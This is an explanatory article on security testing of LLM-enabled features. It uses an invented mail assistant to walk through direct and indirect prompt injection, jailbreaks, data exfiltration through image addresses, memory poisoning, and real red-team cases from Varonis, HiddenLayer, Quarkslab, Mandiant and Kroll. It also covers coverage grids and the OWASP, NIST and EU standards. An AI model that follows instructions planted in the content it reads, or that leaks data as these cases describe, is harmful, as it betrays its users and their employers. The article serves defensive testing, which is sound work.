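# Security testing of LLM-enabled features and integrations: methods and coverage gaps

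## LLM-enabled features and the untrusted text they read

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM-enabled feature is a part of a software product in which an LLM processes text and its output is shown to a user or triggers an action. Software companies have built such features into mail clients, browsers, office suites, code editors and customer-service desks. Many of these features read text that neither the user nor the feature's developer wrote, such as incoming mail, shared documents, web pages and code from public repositories. Most of this text is harmless, but all of it counts as untrusted content because the product does not control who writes it.

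Security testing of an LLM-enabled feature means attacking it with the owner's permission to learn what an outsider could make it do. Testers have attacked ordinary software this way for decades, but an attack on an LLM-enabled feature may be a single well-placed paragraph of English. The same paragraph can work on one attempt and fail on the next because models usually pick each token with some randomness. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", as the developer Simon Willison reported in *Prompt injection* (2025).

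### A mail assistant and one request

The example throughout is an invented mail assistant. It reads messages, attachments, calendar invitations and the web pages that messages link to. It also searches the user's files, drafts and sends replies, displays images, runs short programs and keeps a memory of notes from one session to the next. This makes it an agent, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines as a system built on a language model that perceives its surroundings, keeps state over several turns, plans and acts towards goals, and changes things by calling tools. A feature that only summarises the message on the screen does much less, so it gives an attacker less to exploit, although a false summary can also do harm.

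Suppose the user types a request to summarise the messages about a trip to Lisbon and answer anyone waiting for a reply.

1. The developer's instructions come first. Long before the user typed anything, the developer wrote a text (the system prompt) that describes the assistant's job, its tools and its limits. The software puts this text at the head of every request.
2. The software adds the user's sentence.
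3. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. Here it asks for a mailbox search. The software runs the search and comes back with four messages, a calendar invitation and a PDF from a hotel.
4. The software appends all of this to the same text. The context, which is everything the model works from, now holds the developer's rules, the user's wish and the words of several strangers, end to end.
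5. The model continues that text. It produces a summary for the screen and another tool call, to send a reply.
6. The software sends the reply from the user's account, appends the result to the context, and the loop runs on until the model produces a final answer.

Suppose an attacker sent one of the four messages. Below some plausible text about travel, it contains a paragraph asking the assistant to send the user's latest contracts to an outside address. The attacker didn't need an account on the system or a break-in, only the victim's email address. If the model's output in step 5 follows that paragraph, the software in step 6 emails the contracts. Without a further check, the software handles a call prompted by the attacker's paragraph just like one prompted by the user's request.

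An entry point is any channel that can bring attacker-written text into step 4, and an exit path is any channel through which data can leave as a result of the model's output. Some exit paths are easy to overlook, such as displaying an image, which the user's program fetches from a web address that can contain data. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in October 2023 on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. According to Willison, text inside a picture led the model to output the address of an image on Rehberger's server, with a summary of the private conversation encoded in the address, and the summary then appeared in the server's log.

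### Why the model has no reliable marker for instructions

Chat models use tags to divide the context into roles, typically one each for the system prompt, the user, the model's own answers and tool output. Training is supposed to make the model give the system prompt priority over the user and treat tool output as information, not as instructions. If models always did this, any instructions in the attacker's paragraph would have no effect, because the paragraph arrives as tool output.

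*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether role tags determine which role a model internally assigns to a passage. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights are public. The passages in which the model reasons to itself scored 85 per cent on average as reasoning with the correct tags and 83 per cent without any tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the same passages again scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text. The scores therefore depended on the style of the passage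 and hardly at all on its tag. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier found the least confusion between roles to 70 per cent where it found the most.

The classifier needs access to a model's internals, so this part of the evidence comes from open models. Ye and colleagues' behavioural tests on closed models suggest the same conclusion, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the activations of the models in most commercial products.

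Security engineers often compare the problem with SQL injection, and the comparison is useful up to a point. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a careless program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. The mail assistant pastes text together in much the same way. SQL injection, however, has a fix, called a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

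Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wanted the same thing for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model of the time already had two such slots, but injections placed in the second still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that this solution looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architectures of the time. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in a December 2025 article, calling the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a cure. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that a database is built to treat commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token.

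Another difference is that a database query can treat a visitor's name as inert data, while the mail assistant's summary has to depend on what a message says. Sometimes the user even wants the assistant to follow instructions in a message ("do what Marta asks for in her mail"). Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop the attack, but it would also disable much of the feature.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing marker between instructions and data into the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation for models that answer a single turn and gives a measure that testers can estimate from outputs alone. An ordinary model initially represents a word with the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture to rotate the vectors of everything labelled as data, so the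 two differ from the first layer on. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without safety training. The improvement doesn't guarantee complete separation, however, and it depends on the surrounding software correctly deciding what to label as data.

David C proposes thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. Testers can confirm a fix for SQL injection by checking in the code that the query now uses parameters, but after a fix for prompt injection they can report only that the attacks they tried no longer work.

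### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The security company Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published its report that September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but failed to do so because the sentence contained a contrary instruction. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, although a tweet had used the phrase in May. In these early cases, the person typing was also the attacker. Within the week, strangers were making a recruitment startup's Twitter bot post absurdities and threats.

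Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user, which they named indirect prompt injection. They mainly tested a chat application they had built, similar to the mail assistant, that could search, open web addresses, read and send mail, consult an address book and write to a memory. It received only prepared content and could not reach real systems. One incoming message made the application forward the same message to the user's contacts, as a computer worm does. In another trial, an instruction stored in the memory took effect again after a reset, once the user asked the application to recall the last conversation.

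Greshake and colleagues also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in a page open in the browser. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but not when the same kind of text came from the page. The attack on GitHub Copilot's code completion worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs. They showed that each attack was possible but did not report how often it succeeded.

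In direct prompt injection, the person using a feature types instructions that override what its developer intended. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in untrusted content that the model reads while serving someone else. The US standards institute NIST calls the version aimed at agents "agent hijacking". A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has forbidden, such as directions for making a weapon.

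| | Who attacks | Who bears the harm | Whose intent the attack overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The person using the feature | Mostly the company that runs it | The developer's |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone whose text the model reads | Mostly the user or the user's employer | The user's, and usually the developer's as well |
| Jailbreak | The person using the model | Whoever the forbidden output hurts | The developer's limits on output |

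Direct prompt injection and jailbreaks overlap, and usage of the terms varies. Willison (2024), quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguishes them by mechanism. Prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the model's own safety filters. However, two widely used catalogues, OWASP's list for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. The distinction matters to buyers because a model that refuses every question about weapons may still follow an injected instruction to send contracts to a stranger, since sending a file is legitimate when the user asks for it.

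The last column of the table matters most when nothing looks wrong. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a seller who controls only the text attached to their own product. The text steered a shopper's assistant towards that product and told it to connect the product to whatever it knew about the shopper. The assistant needed no extra permissions, the product facts did not change, and the shopper made the final choice. Compared with neutral text, the seller's text raised the rate at which shoppers approved the product in all 18 combinations of test environment and shopper model. The average increase ranged from 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points, depending on the environment. The shoppers were language models, so the figures may not carry over to people. But a tester who looked only for forbidden output or unauthorised tool calls would have passed this assistant.

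### Five kinds of test

Companies report tests of LLM-enabled features under five names, which they often use loosely. Asking what each kind of test is meant to find out helps to tell them apart.

A vulnerability scan automatically checks a product for known weaknesses. For example, a tool might send thousands of stored attack prompts and flag suspicious replies. In a penetration test, people work for a fixed time within an agreed scope to find out whether a skilled attacker could get through, and how. A red-team exercise starts from an adversary's aim, such as obtaining the folder of contracts, and tests whether the adversary could achieve it by any route, and often whether the defenders would notice. AI developers also use "red teaming" for almost any hostile prompting of a model, so readers can learn little about a test from the term alone.

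A benchmark compares several systems by giving them the same tasks and scoring them under the same rule. The resulting ranking applies to those tasks, which may or may not resemble the product in question. In a bug bounty, a company offers to pay outsiders for flaws they report. The results show what people the company did not select can find for the payment offered and under the published rules.

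The meaning of a clean result depends on the testing method. A clean scan of the mail assistant means that the scanner's stored prompts failed. If a bug bounty receives no reports, the assistant may be sound, the reward may be too small, or the rules may exclude prompt injection.

### A link that fills in the user's prompt

Many chat assistants accept a prompt in a web address and run it as soon as someone opens the link. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal that used such a link. When the victim clicked it, the attacker's prompt ran in the victim's logged-in session as if the victim had typed it. Copilot then sent personal data to an outside server, which replied with further instructions, and the exchange continued after the victim had closed the chat. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

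If the mail assistant accepted links of this kind, an attack through one would be indirect prompt injection, because untrusted content is whatever reaches the model from someone other than the user or the developer, by whatever channel. The attack would resemble direct injection in that the text arrives in the user's turn and the software labels it as the user's. But it fits the table's description of indirect injection, since a stranger wrote the text, the user bears the harm, and the user intended only to open a page. Greshake and colleagues had already described the most similar attack, which they called user-driven injection, where the victim copies text from the attacker's website and pastes it into the chat. The attack also partly resembles a jailbreak, since Varonis had to word the prompt to get around Copilot's safeguards against leaking data.

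Classifying this attack as direct prompt injection would lead testers to look in the wrong place. A defence that marks retrieved content as data does not stop it, because the text never passes through retrieval. A tester who types the same prompt into the chat box sees the assistant handle a user's data at that user's own request, and may reasonably dismiss the behaviour as harmless. A benchmark that hides its attacks in documents and web pages does not include this case. Penetration testers could find it if their agreed scope includes the code that opens links, but a scoping document may well list that code under the website and leave it out of the test of the assistant.

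## Attack classes and the meaning of test coverage

Testers usually plan their work from a list of attack classes and often organize their reports by the same list. The six classes below cover most of what such lists contain. They overlap because injection is a way into the system and most of the others are harms that can follow from it, so one planted email may count under three or four classes.

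### What testers try and what counts as success

To test for injection, the tester places instructions where the model will read them, either in the user's turn or in content that seems to come from a third party. The tester should define the intended result beforehand. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from January 2025, describes tests that pair a legitimate task from the user with an attacker's task planted in data the agent encounters while working. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. Some testers only try to make the model print a nonsense word chosen in advance, which shows that the planted text influenced the output but not that anyone could use it to do harm.

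To test whether an assistant discloses private data, a tester plants an invented string, often called a canary, in a file or another user's mailbox and tries to make the assistant reveal it. The attack succeeds if the string turns up where it should not, such as on the tester's own server. Testers also try to extract the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. They have to compare the output with the real prompt because a model can make up a convincing one.

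Unsafe output handling is a fault in the software around the model. The tester gets the model to produce text that another program will interpret, such as a script, a database query or a shell command, and then checks what that program does. The attack succeeds if the script runs, the query returns rows that the user is not allowed to see, or the command executes. If a mail client displays the script as plain text, the attack has failed, even though the model produced the text the tester wanted.

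For excessive permissions, the tester uses the configuration to compare what the feature can do with what its job requires. For example, an assistant that only drafts replies does not need permission to delete messages. The tester then tries to trigger a deletion through the model, and the attack succeeds if the software deletes something the user never asked it to delete. An unneeded permission is worth reporting even if every attempt to abuse it failed, because a differently worded attack might work.

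In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants text that the feature stores and reads later. Many features use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds matching passages to the context. The tester puts a document into that collection, or gets the assistant to save a false note in its memory, and later asks an ordinary question in a fresh session. The attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted text and the text changes the answer or action. Published success rates may cover only the planting step. Chu cites a 98.2 per cent injection success rate for MINJA, an attack on agent memory that uses only queries, but that figure doesn't measure the harm the planted records did afterwards.

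A test for resource exhaustion needs a limit that the tester and the owner agree on in advance, in money, time or number of tool calls. The tester sends input that makes the model write at great length or keeps the agent in a loop, for example through web pages that each point to the next. The attack succeeds if it exceeds the limit or causes a loss of service for other users. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's reply to a US government inquiry, points out that attackers can exploit the large amount of computation language models need, and that agents can also get stuck in loops with no attacker involved.

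### How the catalogues divide the field

OWASP, an open community that publishes free guidance on software security, announced the latest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in September (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the risks are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (which includes excessive permissions), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (OWASP's name for resource exhaustion), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling.

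The ranking is based on a vote among practitioners. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the project also checked the vote for this edition against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked far higher in the incident data than in the vote. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, whom OWASP quotes, considers excessive agency the clearest match between expert opinion and the incident data. But the databases contain flaws that somebody looked for and reported, so the numbers reflect researchers' attention as well as attackers' choices.

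Two changed definitions affect what a tester has to try. "Hidden context exposure" replaces "system prompt leakage" and, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains, extends to any context not meant for the user that an attacker can read back. For the mail assistant, that could include tool descriptions as well as the system prompt. Improper output handling fell to tenth place, but Invicti notes that it now explicitly covers programs that fetch addresses automatically. This category includes the image address that carried a private conversation to Rehberger's server.

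OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) covers systems that act on their own. According to Real Python, the list includes risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents that have no equivalent in a single exchange with a model.

NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), published on 9 November, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A tester who uses this taxonomy has to write down what the imagined attacker knows and can do, which OWASP's category names don't specify.

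MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue by the US non-profit MITRE, lists attackers' techniques and illustrates them with cases. Its entry on indirect prompt injection, as reproduced on the website PromptRiskDB, includes a February 2026 exercise by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer. In the exercise, a web page caused the open-source assistant OpenClaw to run a malicious script. The script planted instructions in the assistant's future system prompts, and the attacker could then send it new commands. The case study keeps together steps that a list of risks would divide among several headings.

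The planted email from the Lisbon example, which makes the assistant send contracts to a stranger, lands in a different place in each catalogue.

| Catalogue | What it sorts | Where the planted email belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for LLM applications | Risks to an application | Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, plus excessive agency if the assistant did not need the right to send files |
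| OWASP list for agentic applications | Risks of systems that act on their own | Goal hijacking |
| NIST taxonomy | Attacks, by stage and by the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge | An attack on a system in use, by someone who controls incoming content and wants private data |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques, with cases that show how attackers combine them | Indirect prompt injection, followed by a technique for getting data out |

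### Why ticking every category is not coverage

*OWASP LLM01*, the 2025 edition's entry on prompt injection, covers both direct and indirect injection. It describes one scenario in which an attacker injects a prompt into a support chatbot and another in which a user asks for a summary of a web page with hidden instructions. A tester who has only typed into the mail assistant's chat box can therefore truthfully mark prompt injection as tested without having sent the assistant an email.

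The same tester can work through the rest of the list from the chat box by asking for the system prompt (disclosure), telling the assistant to remember something false (poisoning), and requesting an endless poem (unbounded consumption). The report then has an entry under each heading, but nobody has tested whether the system resists a stranger who can only send mail.

*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis, shows how naturally testing by category leads to measuring coverage by category. It builds a library of 279 prompts from six OWASP categories, including 52 for exposure of sensitive data and 82 specific to RAG, and presents a coverage matrix by OWASP category. The library makes tests repeatable, which OWASP's list alone does not. But a matrix of this kind doesn't show whether any of the prompts was ever delivered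 to the mail assistant in a calendar invitation.

Chu makes a broader objection to sorting by attack type. A numerical disturbance of a model's input and a poisoned document in its memory can both be called "adversarial input", but defence against the first belongs in the model, while defence against the second belongs in the software that manages the memory. Chu instead sorted 116 research papers into a grid of seven layers of an agent system and four time spans, from a single model call to effects across sessions. Seven of the 28 cells contained no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions.

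Only one person assigned the papers to cells, and Chu does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than plus or minus one. The survey also left out most vendor reports and conference talks, so companies may have defences that the grid does not show. The grid covers published research and not what a particular company tested, but a company can draw the same kind of grid for its own product.

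### Entry point, effect and attacker ability

A test exercises a combination when the tester sends at least one attack through a given entry point, aims it at a given harmful effect, assumes a given attacker ability, and has a rule for deciding whether it worked. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

coverage = relevant combinations exercised ÷ all relevant combinations

For the mail assistant, six entry points and five effects give 30 cells at each level of attacker ability. Each cell in the table contains one example of what a tester could try to cause.

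| Entry point | Leak | Unwanted action | Code execution | False answer | Lasting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | The user extracts the system prompt | The user gets round a limit on sending | The user runs a program outside the permitted folder | The user makes the assistant state a false company rule | The user stores a note that turns off a warning |
| Mail body | Contracts go to a stranger | The assistant deletes messages | The assistant runs a program the sender described | The summary omits a cancellation | A stored note copies future replies to the sender |
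| Attachment | An image address carries a file's contents out | The assistant confirms an order | A spreadsheet leads the assistant to run a harmful script | The assistant reports the wrong invoice total | A PDF plants a false bank account in memory |
| Invitation | The reply to the organiser lists private appointments | The assistant cancels another meeting | Text from the location field ends up in a command | The assistant gives the wrong venue | A note in memory makes the assistant accept every later invitation from the organiser |
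| Web page | The next address the assistant opens contains mailbox data | The assistant forwards the page to all contacts | The assistant downloads and runs a file | The assistant recommends the page owner's hotel | The page adds a false preference to memory |
| Memory | An old note causes a leak in a new session | An old note causes the assistant to send mail | An old note adds a command to a program | An old note distorts later summaries | The note restores itself after the user deletes it |

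A chat-box test that tries all five effects covers the five cells in the top row, or 17 per cent of the grid. In that row the attacker is the user, who can already read the mailbox, so the results are weak evidence of what a stranger could do. The memory row also needs a different procedure, because the attacker's note must already have reached the memory by some other route. The tester either plants the note in advance or runs the whole attack over two sessions.

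The count of 30 cells depends on choices the tester should state. This table has no column for resource exhaustion, and adding one would give 36 cells. Adding a row for links that fill in the user's prompt, which Varonis used against Copilot, would make seven rows and lower the chat-box test's share to one in seven. If the assistant cannot run programs, the code column does not apply. The owner needs to confirm this from the design, because the model's output is not proof that it cannot run code.

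Attacker ability is the third dimension. Li and colleagues list several kinds of adversary for agent systems: people who control outside content, suppliers of components, attackers on the network, insiders, and those with access to the user's device. For the mail assistant, outsiders who write content matter most, and they differ in ability. One might send a single email and never see the result, another might send a hundred and learn from the replies, and a third might know the system prompt and practise on a copy of the product. These three levels bring the grid to 90 combinations, and a chat-box test at one level covers 5 of them, about 6 per cent.

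Attacks that work can go undetected in untested combinations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found such a gap in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. The original attacks did not include running a program from an untrusted address, stealing user data in bulk or sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI added all three, and the agent frequently followed the malicious instructions.

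### The objection that cells differ in risk

The thirty cells do not represent equal risks. A false hotel recommendation is annoying, while a script running on the user's computer can enable almost any further attack. A team could test the 15 easiest cells and report 50 per cent coverage without testing the most serious ones.

The NIST blog post supports this objection with figures. CAISI tried five attacker tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the rates for individual tasks were far above and below it. Attempts to run a malicious script often succeeded and would do great harm. Attempts to steal a large amount of data succeeded less often, but the post warns against neglecting them for that reason. The agent ran on a model from October 2024, so the rates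 are out of date, but the reasoning still holds and applies to coverage as much as to success rates.

The obvious remedy is to weight each cell by its likelihood and harm, then divide the weight of the tested cells by the weight of all relevant cells. Suppose the mail assistant's owner gives each chat-box cell a weight of 1, each mail-body cell 5, each attachment or web-page cell 3, and each invitation or memory cell 2, so that each column adds up to 16. Coverage from the chat-box test falls from 17 to 6 per cent, and coverage from a test of the mail body alone rises from 17 to 31 per cent. For a public chatbot that reads no outside content, the chat box would get most of the weight, and the same chat-box test would give much higher coverage.

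These weights are invented, and real ones would also be partly guesswork. The owner knows reasonably well how harmful a leak of contracts would be, but can only guess how likely an invitation is to cause one until somebody has tried the attack. Untested cells can therefore get low weights just because nobody has found anything in them.

Cells are also not independent. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks in AgentDojo's simulated office, the attacks also worked in its travel, messaging and banking environments. Success in one cell is therefore a reason to expect success in neighbouring cells, but failure in one is not a reason to expect failure in the others, because each channel may pass through different software. For example, the safeguard that Greshake and colleagues met in Bing Chat covered typed jailbreaks but not web pages, so a tester who tried only the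 chat box would have been falsely reassured.

The unweighted grid is still useful as a record of what nobody has tried, and the weights help testers decide what to test next. A single percentage, weighted or not, can't replace the list of cells, because a buyer who learns that a test reached 40 per cent of the grid still needs to know whether that part included the mail body.

### What standards and law ask for in late 2026

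Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty here, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It would usually not cover an ordinary mail assistant, though it could cover one that sorted applications for a personnel department. The article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, output or performance. An attack through hidden instructions in an email fits that description. The article's examples of AI-specific attacks are poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection or prescribe a test with third-party content.

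The EU has also postponed the duty. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

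In the United States, NIST has worked towards voluntary guidance. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, NIST names indirect prompt injection as a risk and asks how to assess the security of a particular agent system. The request does not set a test. It covers systems that can change something outside themselves, and generally excludes chatbots and RAG systems that do not act autonomously. The mail assistant is in scope because it sends mail, but a feature that only summarises the same mail is not, even though a stranger's text can falsify the summary. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count more than 80 substantive replies to the request.

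Two NIST documents on agents followed in the autumn. Both write "super intelligence" where earlier ones wrote "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on official wording, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. The first, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions. The term excludes anything an adversarial source directed, so actions produced by prompt injection do not count, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. An agent that leaked contracts because of a planted email would fall outside this definition.

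Hamin's draft taxonomy, also from autumn, deals directly with attacks on agents. NIST (2026) invited comments on it until 18 December and said it was meant to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides. The taxonomy gives testers terms for describing an attack through a third party's content, but leaves the test procedure to those later documents.

The OWASP AI Testing Guide comes closest to specifying such a test. OWASP (2025) released version 1 on 26 November 2025 as a voluntary standard for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems, with repeatable test cases for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. The guide's public repository lists 32 tests, including one for prompt injection and a separate one, AITG-APP-02, for indirect prompt injection. Because the two are separate, a tester cannot complete the indirect injection test by typing as the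 user, a substitution that the Top 10 allows. However, none of the 32 titles mentions mail, calendar invitations or memory, so readers of a report that only lists AITG-APP-02 as passed cannot tell which channels carried the attack.

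## Penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties

When a company hires experts to attack an LLM-enabled feature, both sides first agree on which channels the experts may use. If the maker of the mail assistant hires two testers for ten working days, the testers will have time to cover only part of the grid of entry points and harms, so what they can find depends largely on decisions made before testing begins.

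### Scope, access and a map of the system

The agreement names the accounts and entry points the testers may use and the harms they may try to cause. To test the mail assistant, they need a mailbox of invented contracts for the victim, an outside mail account for the attacker, and their own server to record any data sent to it. They also need a spending limit and someone to call if an attack starts forwarding itself to real customers.

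Access to source code changes what testers can find in a ten-day test. *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026), an account of recurring faults by the German security company cirosec, contrasts two ways of testing the component that turns the model's formatted text into a web page. In black-box testing, testers without the code try many attacks in batches. cirosec's testers instead read the component's code and settings, because it may be able to display buttons, forms and citation boxes as well as links and images, and an attacker could try to make the model produce any of these. Black-box testing is closer to an outside attacker's position, but a real attacker isn't limited to ten days, so testers who have the code may give a better idea of what a patient attacker would eventually find.

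The testers then list every source of text and every tool, along with the account under which each tool runs. cirosec often finds tools that run under one generic account with far wider access than the user has, without any further check of the user's rights. An injected instruction can then fetch records that the user could not have opened. According to cirosec, many organisations also don't know which AI functions are active in their own software, so the list of features may include some they were unaware of.

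The first lesson in the Microsoft AI red team's January 2025 report on testing 100 generative AI products is to understand what a system can do and where people use it. In one case that had little to do with language, a video-processing product contained an outdated component, and a specially made video file could make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The team has since published a taxonomy of agent failures that includes memory poisoning. Microsoft says attackers can poison an agent's memory through links with a pre-filled prompt and embedded hidden instructions, among other routes. The mail assistant's map should include both of these routes.

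### Planting content as an outsider would

Planting an attack in two stages helps the owner tell whether the model resisted it or never received it. Testers first put the malicious instruction directly into a tool's result to see whether the model follows it. They then try to get the same text into that result from outside, using only what a stranger would have, such as the victim's email address. The second stage can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, for example because a spam filter removes the message or the mailbox search never returns it.

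Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a retailer's refund service that read photographs of receipts and sent doubtful cases to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over an invoice image, and the service approved the refund immediately, without manual review. The customer was the attacker, so the case is closer to direct than to indirect injection, but someone testing only typed messages would have missed it. In some of the applications cirosec tested, hidden instructions in internal document stores and on outside websites changed the answers given to users who were unaware of them. Testers checking for this need to know who can edit the documents, because if every employee can, an attacker needs only one compromised account to plant the text.

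Some entry points are not visible in the user interface. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test that Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, ran on a banking chatbot before it went live. The application sent the conversation history back to the server in an easily edited form. The testers intercepted it and added false system messages, which the model treated as genuine, and they were able to make unauthorised changes to accounts. They also found an exposed interface that allowed SQL injection and gave them remote control of the database server without having to manipulate the model.

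Daniels and Muneer recommend discarding any system message that arrives from the browser and adding a cryptographic signature to the conversation history so that the server can detect changes. Testers can verify both measures in the code. But the signature proves only that nobody has altered the history since the server signed it. If the history already contained a stranger's email with an injected instruction, the server signed that instruction too.

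### From a patient's chat to the administrator's account

In a red-team exercise, the French security company Quarkslab started with a low-privileged account on a customer's production system and gained control of the whole platform by combining flaws. To protect the customer, the published write-up reproduces these flaws in an invented medical assistant.

1. They sent a large number of stored prompts with Spikee, a tool for testing LLM applications. The service set no effective limit on how many a user could send, which was itself a flaw.
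2. The replies showed that the model would include an image from an address of the user's choosing. Such an image could carry medical data out, but only if a victim submitted the prompt.
3. The testers then got the model to include a short script in its reply. The page displayed the reply without making it safe, and the script ran in the tester's own browser. A suitable Content Security Policy, a set of rules that tells the browser what a page may load and run, would have blocked it.
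4. The script could read the session cookie, which identifies a logged-in user, because the developers had not set the flag that hides the cookie from scripts.
5. Every conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked whether the person opening it was its owner. The testers could therefore send someone else a link to the conversation that contained the script.
6. When an administrator opened the link, the script sent the administrator's cookie to the testers, who used it to log in as that administrator.

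The attack started in the chat box, but at step 5 it could harm someone other than the attacker, because another person could open the same conversation. Testers who give the chat box a low weight in their coverage grid because users seem able to harm only themselves there should therefore check who else sees its output, including support staff who review flagged conversations.

Most of these flaws look modest individually. Quarkslab's main recommendation is to treat the model's output as untrusted and make it safe before display, which would have stopped the script at step 3. Checking who owns a conversation would have stopped the delivery at step 5. Hiding the cookie would have helped less, because a script running in an administrator's page can still act as the administrator while the page is open. None of these fixes requires a model that resists injection better.

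cirosec reports much the same combination from its own work. It regularly finds missing or weak Content Security Policies, a fault that testers usually rate as uncritical, and in one recent test the policy allowed images from a domain that an attacker controlled. The testers could then get the model to put customers' email addresses into an image address. A team that has tested websites for years will know these faults well, but it has to look for them on the path from the model to the screen, where developers tend to trust the text because their own system produced it.

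### Repeating, rating and retesting

Quarkslab built its demonstration on a customised model because the one used in the original exercise was no longer available. Nobody can now measure how often the original model would have produced the script. Testers should therefore count attempts and successes during the test, and start each attempt in a fresh session so that earlier replies do not influence it.

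The number of attempts matters more than it does for ordinary software. If an attack works one time in ten, testers need 29 independent attempts to have a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.953). With a few dozen cells to test and several wordings for each, they cannot do this by hand in ten days, so they need at least a script to send the attacks and record the results.

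When rating a finding, testers consider who is harmed and what the victim has to do. Microsoft's severity classification gives its highest rating, Critical, to a prompt injection that, without any user interaction, takes another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user. The planted email in the Lisbon example comes close, although the victim asks for a summary. Testers should rate the final result of a chain as well as each flaw in it, or the owner may put off fixing five "low" findings that together let an attacker take over the administrator's account.

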